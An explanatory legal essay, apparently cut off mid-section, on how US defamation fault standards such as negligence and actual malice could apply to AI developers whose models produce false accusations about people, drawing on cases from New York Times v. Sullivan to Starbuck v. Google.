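# Reckless disregard for truth as an engineering standard for AI developers

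## Negligence, recklessness and knowledge in the law of defamation

James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that in late May 2025 the AI-written summaries above Google's search results stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his defamation suit go forward in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), but Keene has not yet proved any of his allegations.

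Defamation is the branch of civil law that lets people recover damages for false statements that injure their reputation. In the United States, many of these cases depend on the publisher's fault. A publisher may know that a statement is false, publish it despite serious doubts about its truth, or merely be careless, and which of these makes the publisher liable depends largely on who the plaintiff is. Judges developed these rules for newspapers, broadcasters and politicians, and now have to apply them to developers, the companies that train language models, and deployers, the companies that put the models into products (often the same firm). No statute or court has yet turned the levels of fault into a full engineering standard that specifies what such a company must test, fix and record about false statements its model makes about people.

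### What a plaintiff has to prove

*Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by two White & Case lawyers, lists four elements of defamation: a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to another person, fault by the publisher, and harm to the plaintiff.

Smolla (2023), in *Stalking, True Threats and the Evolving Meaning of Intent*, divides the first element into three requirements. The statement must be factual, which excludes name-calling and obvious exaggeration. It must tend to damage reputation. It must also be false in substance, meaning that the truth would have left a different impression on the reader. A chatbot's claim that an acquitted person was convicted meets all three requirements, while getting the year of a genuine fraud conviction wrong is probably not defamatory.

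In defamation law, a statement is published once it reaches at least one person other than its subject. A man who asks a chatbot about himself, and is the only person to see the answer, has no defamation claim based on that answer alone. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unsettled whether it also covers text that a company's own model generates.

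Fault is the difficult element when the false statement is a hallucination, meaning one that a language model produces as if it were fact, without support in its sources. Nobody at the company chose the sentence, and usually nobody there read it before the user did. A model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. Training builds in a great deal of true information, but nothing in the basic process checks a finished sentence against the facts. The likely continuation is usually true if the training text contained plenty about a person. The statistics of training make errors most likely when it contained little, yet the model still produces a fluent continuation. A model can also confuse two people. The law firm Haynes Boone describes a suit by Jeffery Battle, a technologist whom Microsoft's Bing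 search allegedly confused with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

### Fault in criminal law

Criminal law has a clear vocabulary for fault. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state criminal law, defines four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose, where the actor wants the harm, will seldom matter for a company whose model generates false claims. A single case can illustrate the other three. A foreman is about to demolish a disused warehouse, and a man is asleep inside.

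The foreman acts knowingly if he is aware that the man is there. Awareness of a high probability that the man is there is also enough, unless the foreman actually believes the building is empty.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, the foreman acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that someone is inside the warehouse. Suppose the night watchman has told him that somebody sleeps there about one night in ten. The foreman reasonably concludes that the warehouse is probably empty and demolishes it without sending anyone to look. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct and what the actor knew. Taking a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, when checking the building would have taken five minutes, would very likely qualify.

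The foreman acts negligently if it never occurred to him that someone might be asleep inside, but it should have. Nobody warned him, but there was bedding by the door, and a reasonable foreman would have gone in to check.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the foreman noticed the risk. Under the Code, even negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, because a conviction may follow. Civil negligence requires only a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm in that position would take, whether or not anyone noticed the risk.

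### Actual malice and the public figure

Defamation law has its own versions of these grades, most of which date from a decade of Supreme Court decisions. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 from the *New York Times* over a civil rights advertisement that contained several factual errors. The Court reversed in *New York Times Company v. Sullivan* (1964), holding that a public official cannot recover for a falsehood about his official conduct unless he proves "actual malice", defined as knowledge that the statement was false or reckless disregard of whether it was. In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures. The justices feared that people who must pay for every honest mistake would also keep quiet about things that are true.

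The phrase "actual malice" is unfortunate because it has nothing to do with spite. The U.S. Supreme Court clarified this within months, in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964). Jim Garrison, the New Orleans district attorney, had called eight local judges lazy and hinted at "racketeer influences" on them, and a Louisiana court convicted him of criminal defamation. Justice Brennan's opinion for the Court reversed the conviction and corrected two errors. It rejected ill will as the test, because a speaker who hates his target but honestly believes what he says is still protected. It also rejected the trial judge's test, which was whether Garrison could reasonably have believed his charges, because that test measures ordinary care and is therefore a negligence test. The Constitution requires more than negligence. The speaker must have had a "high degree of awareness" that the statement was probably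 false.

A case decided four years later made clear how much more was required. In June 1962 a Louisiana political candidate named St. Amant read a union member's sworn statement on television. It implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from the president of a Teamsters local. The state's highest court found St. Amant reckless, and its reasons list what a careful publisher would have done differently. He had no personal knowledge of Thompson's activities. He relied on one informant, and the record contained no evidence of that man's reputation for truthfulness. He did not check with others in the union office who might have known, and he did not consider whether he was defaming anyone.

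In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiff had not proved reckless disregard for the truth. Justice White wrote that a plaintiff needs evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts as to the truth of his publication." Whether a prudent person would have published, or would have investigated first, does not determine whether the defendant was reckless.

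White acknowledged the objection that such a rule rewards ignorance, since a publisher who never checks a story will never doubt it. He conceded that plaintiffs might win less often than under a prudent-publisher rule, but he accepted this because a standard of ordinary care would deter people from making true statements about officials as well as false ones. He added that a defendant cannot win simply by swearing to his good faith, since a jury may infer doubt from circumstances such as a wildly improbable story. Justice Fortas, the only dissenter, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check the accusation before he broadcast it. That duty closely resembles what a developer would call pre-release testing, but the majority declined to treat a breach of it as enough on its own for liability where the plaintiff is a public figure.

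A public figure also carries a heavier burden of proof. In most civil cases the plaintiff wins by showing that his version of the facts is more likely than not. A public figure must prove actual malice with what the Court in *Sullivan* called "convincing clarity", now known as clear and convincing evidence. This usually means showing that actual malice is "highly probable", a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

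The publisher's estimate of how likely a statement was to be false is easy to confuse with how sure the jury must be about what the publisher thought. A jury can find actual malice if it is almost certain that an editor had serious doubts about a story, even if the editor had nothing stronger than doubts, but not if it thinks it only 60% likely that the editor knew the story was a lie.

### Private figures and negligence

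Most people a chatbot might be asked about are not public figures, and the governing case for them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. The John Birch Society's magazine, *American Opinion*, called Gertz a "Leninist", implied that he had a criminal record, and portrayed him as an architect of a plot to frame the officer. The charges were false, and the managing editor had made no effort to verify them.

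The lower courts applied the actual malice rule because the article concerned a public issue, and Gertz lost. The editor knew nothing about Gertz except what the article said, so he had no cause to doubt it. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Powell reasoned that private people have less access to the press to answer a lie and, more importantly, have not volunteered for public scrutiny. States may therefore choose their own standard for private figures "so long as they do not impose liability without fault." A private figure usually needs to show only negligence, as the media lawyer Marc Fuller explains for the Dallas Bar Association (2026). On the evidence then before the courts, the editor's ignorance protected him under the actual malice rule, but it would count against him under a negligence rule.

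Powell limited the holding to statements whose substance makes the danger to reputation apparent. He left open the case of a misstatement that would not have warned a reasonably prudent editor of that danger. This limit matters more for software than it did for magazines, because the danger in an accusation of murder is apparent at least to someone who reads it before publication, but software may publish one that nobody has read.

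Classifying a plaintiff as a public or private figure takes judgment. Some people are so famous that they count as public figures for every purpose. More often a person steps or is drawn into a particular controversy and becomes a public figure for that controversy alone. Gertz had published books and served as an officer of civic groups, yet none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and the Court classed him as private. Keene, an author whose story became a television series, could plausibly be classed as either. A developer cannot count on knowing in advance whether the subject of a user's question is a public figure. If it designs only for the actual malice standard, it will be underprepared for questions about private figures, who make up most of the population.

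Even a private figure must sometimes prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Under *Gertz*, a plaintiff who proves only negligence may recover only for actual injury. This includes humiliation, mental anguish and damage to reputation as well as lost money, but the plaintiff must present evidence of the injury. Presumed damages, which a jury may award without proof of harm, and punitive damages both require actual malice.

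In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) the Court confined this restriction to statements on matters of public concern. The case involved a false credit report sent to five subscribers, and the tiny audience helped persuade the justices that the matter was private. It is debatable whether a chatbot's answer to a single user resembles that credit report or a newspaper story. The answer can affect the damages a plaintiff recovers, because a hallucination that only a few people saw may leave little injury to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which Haynes Boone calls the first known US decision on AI defamation with thorough reasoning, the only person who read the output did not believe it.

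### Doubt about a statement, risk in an activity

Reckless disregard for truth sounds like recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*, and both require the defendant to have been actually aware, but of different things.

Criminal recklessness involves a risk that may be far below 50%. The Model Penal Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. The judgment depends on the nature and purpose of the conduct, so even a small risk can be unjustified when the harm would be grave and the precaution is easy to take. The foreman was reckless even while believing, with good reason, that the warehouse was probably empty.

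Reckless disregard requires doubt that the particular statement is true. Suppose an editor has a report that a candidate for mayor was once convicted of fraud. She thinks it is about 90% likely to be right, and one call to the courthouse would settle it. She prints the story without calling, and it turns out to be false. By the foreman's standard, she has consciously taken a one-in-ten risk of ruining a reputation, with no good reason for not calling. Under *St. Amant* she probably wins, because she believed the story and failure to investigate does not by itself establish bad faith. The gravity of the charge does not change the test; White dismissed St. Amant's heedlessness of the consequences for Thompson as "colorless". If the story were about a private figure, she would probably lose, because a careful editor would have called.

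It is not entirely clear how much doubt counts as serious. Brennan's "probable falsity" suggests a publisher who thinks the statement is more likely false than true, but "serious doubts" could also describe someone who puts the chance of falsity at a third. White used both phrases within a page of each other, gave no percentage, and said that no single definition could capture reckless disregard. Neither phrase would easily describe a publisher who sees a one-in-ten chance that the statement is false.

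The Supreme Court has since applied the risk version to speech. Billy Counterman sent a Colorado musician a long stream of unwanted Facebook messages, some of them menacing, and a jury convicted him under the state's stalking law. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), as Smolla recounts, Justice Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority that a state must prove the speaker was at least reckless before it may punish a threat. She took the reasoning from defamation law, which she called "the best known and best theorized example" of shielding some bad speech to avoid deterring good speech. But she took the definition of recklessness from criminal law. The speaker must have "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his words as threatening violence. It is enough that he knew they could be taken that way and sent them anyway. Smolla thinks this puts the test much closer to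 an objective standard than it first appears.

If courts applied Kagan's formula to defamation, the editor who was 90% confident could be liable despite believing her story. *Counterman* was a case about threats, however, and it left the serious-doubts test from *St. Amant* in place. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have both called for the Court to reconsider *Sullivan*, but Smolla finds it hard to see even a fourth vote for taking up the question, given how heavily the *Counterman* majority relied on *Sullivan*'s logic. For now, developers should expect that public figures who sue them will have to prove they had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

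A company that has measured how often its model attributes crimes to innocent people knows about a risk, much as the foreman knew about the risk in his warehouse. That knowledge does not show that anyone at the company doubted a particular sentence about James Keene, since it may be that no employee read the sentence before he complained about it.

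## What courts accept as evidence of reckless disregard

Publishers almost never admit in court that they had serious doubts about a story, so a public figure has to prove those doubts from circumstantial evidence, such as what the publisher knew, whom it asked, what it left unread, and how its witnesses explain the omissions. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989) that plaintiffs may rely on such evidence. Whether the evidence is strong enough is a question of law, so appeal judges review the whole record themselves instead of simply deferring to the jury.

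The leading cases concern editors, reporters and politicians, so any counterpart inside an AI company is an inference.

### Improbable stories and doubtful informants

Justice White wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *St. Amant*, the case about the union member's sworn statement. He said a jury will probably not believe a publisher who testifies to his good faith if he made the story up, based it wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, or published a claim so inherently improbable that only a reckless man would have circulated it. A jury may also find recklessness where there were "obvious reasons to doubt" the informant or the accuracy of his report.

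None of this described St. Amant. He had known his informant, Albin, for about eight months, and he testified that he had verified other parts of Albin's information and had affidavits from other people. Albin had sworn to his answers in front of reporters and seemed to be putting himself in danger by talking. White counted the lack of evidence about Albin's reputation against the plaintiff, who had the burden of proof. By the same reasoning, a developer that has never measured its model's accuracy about people may be safer in a lawsuit by a public figure than one that measured it and found it poor. Later cases only partly correct this uncomfortable result.

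Search assistants that answer from web pages offer a fairly close parallel to the anonymous telephone call. Suppose a deployer includes an anonymous message board among its sources, knowing that nobody checks the posts, and the assistant repeats a post accusing a mayor of bribery. White's publisher knows that a particular story rests on the call, while the deployer's staff know only that some answers rest on the board. The case against them is stronger if they have seen the assistant take accusations from the board before.

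The improbability of a claim is weaker evidence of reckless disregard. If a chatbot states that a sitting senator is serving a life sentence for murder, anyone at the company who read the claim would doubt it, but normally nobody there has read it. The evidence would be stronger if the company ran a filter that scored claims for plausibility and its staff had decided to let low-scoring claims through. A plaintiff could then argue that people at the company had chosen to publish statements that their own system scored as implausible. Whether a logged score counts as doubt on the part of anyone at the company is an open question.

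The model can also be compared to an unreliable informant, but the strength of the comparison depends on the model's error rate for the relevant query class, meaning a group of similar questions, such as those about the criminal records of state legislators. If company tests show that 2% of the model's accusations in that class are false, someone who knows the figure has no obvious reason to doubt the next one. If 70% are false, that person has reason to think the next accusation is probably false, even without seeing it. At rates like that, knowing the risk comes close to the "high degree of awareness" of probable falsity that *Garrison* requires, though a defendant would still object that nobody doubted the individual sentence.

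### Is a hallucination a fabricated story?

White's example of the invented story suggests an argument against developers: a fabricated story shows actual malice, and a hallucination is fabricated, so a hallucination shows actual malice.

The opening premise is already stronger than what White wrote. He said only that a defendant would be unlikely to persuade a jury of his good faith if the story was "fabricated by the defendant" or the product of his imagination. Fabrication is such good evidence of knowledge because the person who invented the story is also the person whose knowledge matters, and he knows that he has no source for it.

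The other premise is true if "fabricated" means the statement has no basis in any source, but false if it means somebody at the company knowingly made the statement up, because nobody there chose the sentence.

So the argument works only if "fabricated" changes its meaning halfway through. If it means "without a source", the opening premise fails, because people can publish baseless stories in good faith, as when an editor reprints a news agency's dispatch without knowing that the agency's correspondent invented it. If it means "knowingly made up", the premise about hallucinations fails, because a model's invention alone is not evidence of what its developer knew.

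A plaintiff might try to strengthen the argument by pointing out that every developer knows its models hallucinate. This is true, but unless the error rate is high for the relevant kind of question, it shows only that the developer knew of a risk. The plaintiff might also argue that the model should be treated like a reporter on the company's staff, whose employer is responsible for what the reporter knows. A court would then have to accept that a model can know it is making something up, and that the law should attribute that knowledge to the company.

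Showing that a model invented a statement can still help a plaintiff. St. Amant could name Albin as his source and explain why he trusted him, but a developer whose model made up a conviction has no source to name. Invented sources also counted in the plaintiff's favor at the pleading stage of *Starbuck v. Google*, a suit over false chatbot statements, when the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed.

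### Skipped checks and the pressure of time

In 1963 the *Saturday Evening Post* accused Wally Butts, athletic director of the University of Georgia, of fixing a football game by giving his team's plays to Alabama's coach. The magazine's source was George Burnett, an Atlanta insurance salesman, who said a telephone fault had let him overhear the two men. The magazine knew Burnett was on probation over bad checks.

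In *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court described the checks the Saturday Evening Post had skipped before accusing Wally Butts of conspiring to fix a football game. The accusation relied on George Burnett's account of a phone call he said he had overheard. Nobody at the magazine looked at Burnett's notes of the call, interviewed the man who was supposedly with him, watched the film of the game, or tried to find out whether Alabama had changed its plans. The writer was not a football expert, and nobody showed the story to one. Justice Harlan noted that the story was "in no sense 'hot news'" and that the editors had recognized the need for a thorough investigation. A jury awarded Butts just over $3 million, the trial judge cut this to $460,000, and the Supreme Court let the reduced award stand.

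On the same day, the Court threw out a $500,000 award against the Associated Press. The agency had reported that Edwin Walker, a former army general, led a charge against federal marshals during a riot at the University of Mississippi in 1962. Its correspondent was on the scene, seemed competent and sent in his account almost at once, and the account was consistent with Walker's public statements. Given the need to report the news quickly, Harlan found no hint of a severe departure from accepted publishing standards.

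*Butts* needs careful handling as a precedent because, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts (1967)* notes, Butts won by five votes to four without a majority for any line of reasoning. Harlan, joined by only three other justices, would have let public figures recover by showing an "extreme departure" from the standards of responsible publishers, which resembles gross negligence. Chief Justice Warren agreed that Butts should win, but he applied the actual malice test and thought the evidence satisfied it. He stressed that the editors made no further inquiries even after Butts and his daughter told them that the account was untrue. In *Harte-Hanks* the Court said plainly that an extreme departure from professional standards does not by itself prove actual malice.

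A model release usually resembles the magazine article more than the riot dispatch. The company chooses the date, often months ahead, so it would struggle to justify skipping a week-long test by claiming urgency. A system answering a live question about a riot, however, has only seconds. Time pressure may therefore excuse a company for not verifying one answer, but not for never having tested answers of that kind.

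The comparison with *Butts* fails because the missing checks would have revealed different things. Every check the magazine skipped concerned one accusation, which the editors had in front of them and which came from a man they had reason to distrust. A pre-release test covers the model's behavior across thousands of questions, before the sentence about the plaintiff exists. Skipping the test may well be negligent, but on its own it is weak evidence of what anyone believed.

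### Purposeful avoidance

The *Journal News* of Hamilton, Ohio, supported the sitting municipal judge in the November 1983 election. His challenger, Daniel Connaughton, had taped an interview in which Patsy Stephens said she had made 40 or 50 cash payments to the judge's court administrator to dispose of minor criminal charges. A week before the vote, the paper ran a front-page story in which Stephens's sister, Alice Thompson, accused Connaughton of offering the two women jobs and a trip to Florida in return for their help.

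The paper's reporters interviewed Connaughton and five other people who had been at the taped interview, and all six denied Thompson's charges. But the managing editor had told his reporters to interview every witness except Stephens, the person best placed to confirm or deny what her sister said. Connaughton also gave the paper his tapes, which would have shown whether he kept switching the recorder off and made sure his own voice was not on it, as Thompson claimed. Nobody at the paper listened to them before publication. By the time of the trial, almost two years later, the editorial director had heard 15 minutes of the two and a half hours of recordings.

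A jury awarded Connaughton $200,000, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. Under *St. Amant*, a mere failure to investigate would not have been enough, but the newspaper had investigated at length while avoiding the evidence most likely to settle the matter. Justice Stevens noted that readers could attribute a denial from Connaughton's supporters to loyalty, whereas a denial from Stephens "would quickly put an end to the story." He thought it likely that the newspaper had deliberately decided not to learn facts that might confirm that the charges were probably false. Such "purposeful avoidance of the truth", he wrote, "is in a different category" from a failure to investigate.

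The most important distinction for a developer is between failing to investigate and avoiding a particular source because of what it would probably reveal. Avoidance, unlike a mere failure to investigate, is evidence that the publisher suspected the answer, and that suspicion makes him reckless. Criminal law has a related doctrine, willful blindness.

Connaughton had other evidence besides the gap in the reporting. Stevens inferred that the jury must have rejected the paper's explanations for that gap, including the editorial director's testimony that he expected nothing new from the tapes. Some of the paper's witnesses also contradicted one another about who had told whom to check what. Two days before the story, and before the paper had interviewed anyone but Thompson about her charges, an editorial had hinted that more could still happen in the race. Stevens thought this could mean that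 the paper had already decided to publish. The paper also favored the incumbent and was competing with the *Cincinnati Enquirer* for readers. Stevens allowed such motives as supporting evidence but held that neither partisanship nor a wish for profit can prove actual malice. A developer's eagerness to launch before a competitor would presumably have the same limited weight.

Suppose a developer plans to test a new model on 5,000 questions about local politicians but cancels the test a week before launch. If the team cancelled because money ran out, or because an earlier test covered the same ground, the cancellation is a failure to investigate. If a manager wrote that everyone knew what the test would show and that the company could not launch with that result on file, the cancellation starts to look like the newspaper's failure to play the tape. Quietly narrowing a test can raise the same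 suspicion. If the company tests senators and film stars but leaves out the county officials on whom the previous model did badly, the omission is a little like the newspaper's failure to interview Stephens when it interviewed everyone else.

Even with the manager's message, the developer's case differs from the newspaper's. Stephens could have told the paper whether its story about Connaughton was false, while the cancelled test would have measured how often the model is wrong about local politicians. The message is good evidence that the manager feared a high error rate, but a court may require doubt about the specific statement that injured the plaintiff.

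In a closer counterpart, a state senator complains that the chatbot calls him a convicted embezzler. The support team could check in ten minutes by entering his name in the chatbot and looking up the court record, but a supervisor tells them not to because they would have to report a confirmed error to the engineers. If the chatbot then repeats the claim, the supervisor has avoided learning the fact on which the senator's case depends.

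A known failure that nobody examines will more often count as negligence than as reckless disregard. For example, an engineer might report that the model confuses people who share a name, and six months later the report might still be in a queue with several hundred others. Software companies have long queues for ordinary reasons, so a jury would need more evidence to find that the company deliberately avoided the truth, such as a note from someone who read the examples, saw how bad they were and told the team to stop collecting them.

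The *Journal News* had reported Thompson's allegations as allegations and had printed Connaughton's response. In his *Harte-Hanks* concurrence, Justice Blackmun wrote that presenting the allegations as established fact would have shown "markedly less regard" for the possibility that they were false. When a chatbot states an accusation as fact, nobody has chosen that tone for the individual sentence, but developers do influence how readily a model expresses uncertainty. If staff trained a model to sound more confident about people while knowing that its hesitant answers were often wrong, a plaintiff could use that decision as supporting evidence.

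### Altered quotations

Janet Malcolm, a *New Yorker* writer, taped several interviews with the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. Her article attributed long quotations to him, and he sued for libel, saying that she had altered his words. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowledge of falsity only if it materially changes the meaning, because libel law overlooks minor inaccuracies.

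Five of the six disputed quotations differed enough from the originals for a jury to find them false, according to the American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law*. Masson still lost in a second trial. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that the jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had written them with the necessary recklessness.

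A similar problem arises when a model summarizes documents and puts altered words inside quotation marks. Under *Masson*, dropping a repeated word would be harmless, but turning "they accused me of taking the money" into "I took the money" would not. A company that counts quotation errors therefore learns more by separating those that change the meaning from those that don't, and automated checks can help find both.

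A writer who edits a quotation can compare the two versions, but the developer's staff have usually seen neither. The case is closer to *Masson* if a product team deliberately lets a summarizer tidy up people's words while keeping the quotation marks, because the team then knows that its product alters quotations. Under *Masson*, that knowledge is not enough. The plaintiff would also have to show that the team knew, or seriously suspected, that the product was materially changing what people had said.

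### Warnings and internal doubts

Dominion Voting Systems supplied voting machines in 28 states for the 2020 US presidential election. In the weeks afterwards, hosts and guests on Fox News said the company had rigged the result against Donald Trump. In *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC*, Davis (2021) set out the facts as Dominion alleged them, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

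The order of events made Dominion's complaint against Fox persuasive. On November 8 the lawyer Sidney Powell said on air that votes had been flipped in Dominion's system. Dominion then sent Fox's reporters and producers emails headed "Setting the record straight", with links to independent sources, and spoke to the network's president. Georgia recounted its paper ballots by hand and confirmed the result. Dominion sent Fox more facts on November 26 and 29. On November 30 Powell told the audience of *Hannity* that an algorithm had shaved votes from Trump. According to the complaint, Sean Hannity did not correct her, although he and his producers had seen evidence against the claim.

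Davis refused to dismiss the case because, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, he found that Dominion had properly alleged actual malice. The parties then exchanged evidence, and Dominion obtained private messages of a kind most plaintiffs never get. In the messages, which Dominion quoted in later court filings, Fox hosts and executives dismissed the fraud claims, and Powell herself, while the network continued to broadcast the claims. In March 2023 Davis ruled that the statements about Dominion were false but left actual malice for a jury. Fox settled for $787.5 million the following month, as the trial was about to begin, so no jury decided whether the messages proved actual malice.

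The content of Dominion's emails matters as well as their number. In *Harte-Hanks*, Justice Stevens quoted an appeals court's remark that publishers need not accept denials, however vehement, because people accused of wrongdoing commonly deny it. Dominion, however, sent evidence that Fox could check. Similarly, ignoring a link to the judgment acquitting the plaintiff would be stronger evidence of a developer's reckless disregard than ignoring a bare "this is false."

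In an AI company, the closest equivalent to the Fox messages is a written internal warning that is overridden to launch a product. Suppose an engineer writes to the head of product that the model invents criminal convictions for local officials and should not be released, and the head of product releases it anyway. If he read the warning, it proves that he knew about the danger. It would carry less weight if he had answered it with reasons, or if the team had made changes and tested the model again before launch.

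The Fox messages were about the specific claims the network was broadcasting, whereas the engineer's warning is about a type of claim. If one of those officials sues, the warning is strong evidence of negligence and of a consciously accepted risk, but weaker evidence that anyone doubted the sentence about that official. The warning is nearly as specific as the Fox messages if it includes examples and the plaintiff's name is among them. Anyone who reads and believes a warning that the model generates the false statement "Councilwoman Ortiz went to prison" knows that the statement is false, and deciding to leave that output in place comes very close to what Dominion alleged.

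### A mistake corrected quickly

In June 2017, after a gunman attacked Republican members of Congress at baseball practice, the *New York Times* published an editorial on political violence. It wrongly suggested that a 2011 mass shooting in Arizona was incited by a map that Sarah Palin's political action committee had circulated, which showed crosshairs over several electoral districts. James Bennet, the editorial page editor, had added the wording while revising a colleague's draft on deadline. Readers objected that evening, and the newspaper corrected the editorial the next day.

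Palin sued and lost before a jury in 2022. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of errors in the first, and in April 2025 a second jury also found the *Times* not liable. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the correction mattered. It fitted the defense's account that Bennet had made an honest mistake under time pressure and tried to put it right once he learned of it. His conduct after publication was evidence of what he had believed when he published.

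A developer that promptly investigates and fixes a false output can argue, as a newspaper that promptly runs a correction can, that its response shows it was not reckless before the complaint. But while a corrected online article stays corrected, a model can repeat the falsehood in different words to another user an hour later, when the developer is already on notice. A quick correction also does little to answer a private figure's claim of negligence.

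### How strongly each kind of conduct points to doubt

The left-hand column lists conduct that courts have ruled or commented on. The ratings on the right are inferences about how strongly each engineering counterpart would suggest that someone responsible had serious doubts about the statement.

| Indicator | Engineering counterpart | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Story invented by the publisher (*St. Amant*) | Hallucinated accusation | None by itself |
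| Unverified anonymous source (*St. Amant*) | Answering from a message board that nobody checks | Weak to moderate; stronger if staff had seen it supply accusations |
| Inherently improbable claim (*St. Amant*) | Absurd accusation that no employee read | Weak; moderate if staff chose to let flagged claims through |
| Obvious reasons to doubt the informant (*St. Amant*) | Known error rate for that query class | Weak at 2%; arguably strong above 50% |
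| Elementary checks skipped without urgency (*Butts*) | Release without testing claims about people | Weak alone; good evidence of negligence |
| Key witness and tapes avoided (*Harte-Hanks*) | Evaluation cancelled because staff feared the result | Strong for awareness of risk, moderate for doubt about one statement |
| Key witness and tapes avoided (*Harte-Hanks*) | Refusal to check a complaint for fear of confirming it | Strong for later repetitions |
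| Failure to investigate (*St. Amant*, *Harte-Hanks*) | Known failure left in a queue | Weak without evidence of a motive to avoid it |
| Altered quotation (*Masson*) | Summarizer that rewrites quoted words | Weak unless staff knew that meanings were changing |
| Internal doubts during broadcasts (*Dominion*) | Launch over a written warning | Moderate if general; strong if it identifies the false statement |
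| Prompt correction (*Palin*) | Quick, effective fix after a complaint | Points away from doubt at the time of publication |

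## Whose knowledge counts, and knowledge of what

The jury in *Harte-Hanks* had to consider what a few journalists believed about one story they had all worked on. A mayor who sues over a chatbot's answer has a harder task, because he must first identify the employees whose beliefs count and then show that they doubted a sentence they had never seen.

### The bring-home requirement

The rule about whose beliefs count goes back to *Sullivan*. When the *New York Times* accepted the civil rights advertisement, its files contained news stories that would have exposed some of the errors, but nobody checked the advertisement against them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the files did not show that the newspaper knew of the errors, because a plaintiff has to prove that the people responsible for the publication had the necessary state of mind.

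Courts have also applied this bring-home requirement outside the press. Yale University wrongly denied confirming a Dongguk University professor's doctorate, although one of its deans had sent the confirmation. In *Dongguk University v. Yale University* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled for Yale because Dongguk could not show that the individuals responsible for the denials had acted with actual malice. The Delaware Supreme Court quoted that decision in *Page v. Oath* (2022), a suit over news articles about Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

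A developer's training data is a little like the newspaper's files in *Sullivan*. The data may include the judgment acquitting a man the model calls a convict, but under *Sullivan* its presence there would not show that anyone at the company knew of the acquittal.

Whether the model's own knowledge could count instead is a deep philosophical question, according to Grimmelmann's *The Defamation Machine*. But the paper adds that lawyers need not accept the philosophers' answer, since they already accept that a corporation can commit defamation. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the more conventional view in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that the actual malice has to be the company's and not the AI's. Under the bring-home requirement, a plaintiff would then have to show that particular people at the company had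 it.

### Who is responsible for an output

At a newspaper, the obvious candidates are the writer and the editor who approved the story. At an AI company, nobody wrote or approved the sentence, though several groups of people influenced it. The staff who trained the model affected how readily it makes accusations, but they may have finished their work a year earlier, and at a different company from the one that deployed it. A product owner decided whether the chatbot would answer questions about named people and which filters would check the answers. An executive approved the release, probably after reading a summary of the test results. The legal department may have had no part in building the model, but it receives the letters from people who say the model defamed them.

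The knowledge that counts seems to be that of people who had the authority to stop the output, since that authority makes an editor responsible for a story she did not write. Before any complaint arrives, these people are the product owner and the executive. Afterwards they also include anyone who can order a block, possibly a lawyer. An engineer who knows that the model is unreliable, but can neither delay the release nor change the product, could testify usefully to what her superiors knew, but her own doubts would probably not be enough to show that the developer was reckless.

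The bring-home requirement can defeat a plaintiff when several people each know part of the truth. Suppose a test engineer knows the model invents convictions for sheriffs, the executive who approved the release never saw her results, and a clerk has a letter from one sheriff enclosing proof of his clean record. The company collectively has enough information to recognize the accusation as false, but neither the executive nor anyone else with authority over the output has done so. In other areas of law, courts commonly attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so it is fair to object that the requirement rewards companies whose departments don't share information.

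If the sheriff were a private figure, he could argue that a careful company would have passed his letter on. As a public figure, he would need more, such as evidence that managers kept the departments apart so that nobody responsible would find out. That would look like the purposeful avoidance in *Harte-Hanks*.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court had to apply the bring-home requirement to a chatbot with almost no earlier decisions to guide her. She took the facts from the complaint, so they are still only allegations.

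Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot based on a language model, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. On December 13 he described the false statements in a post on X, tagging Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean, a chief scientist. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails. In February 2024 Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini. Starbuck posted again on February 22, tagging Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed him on X. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had handed in her resignation.

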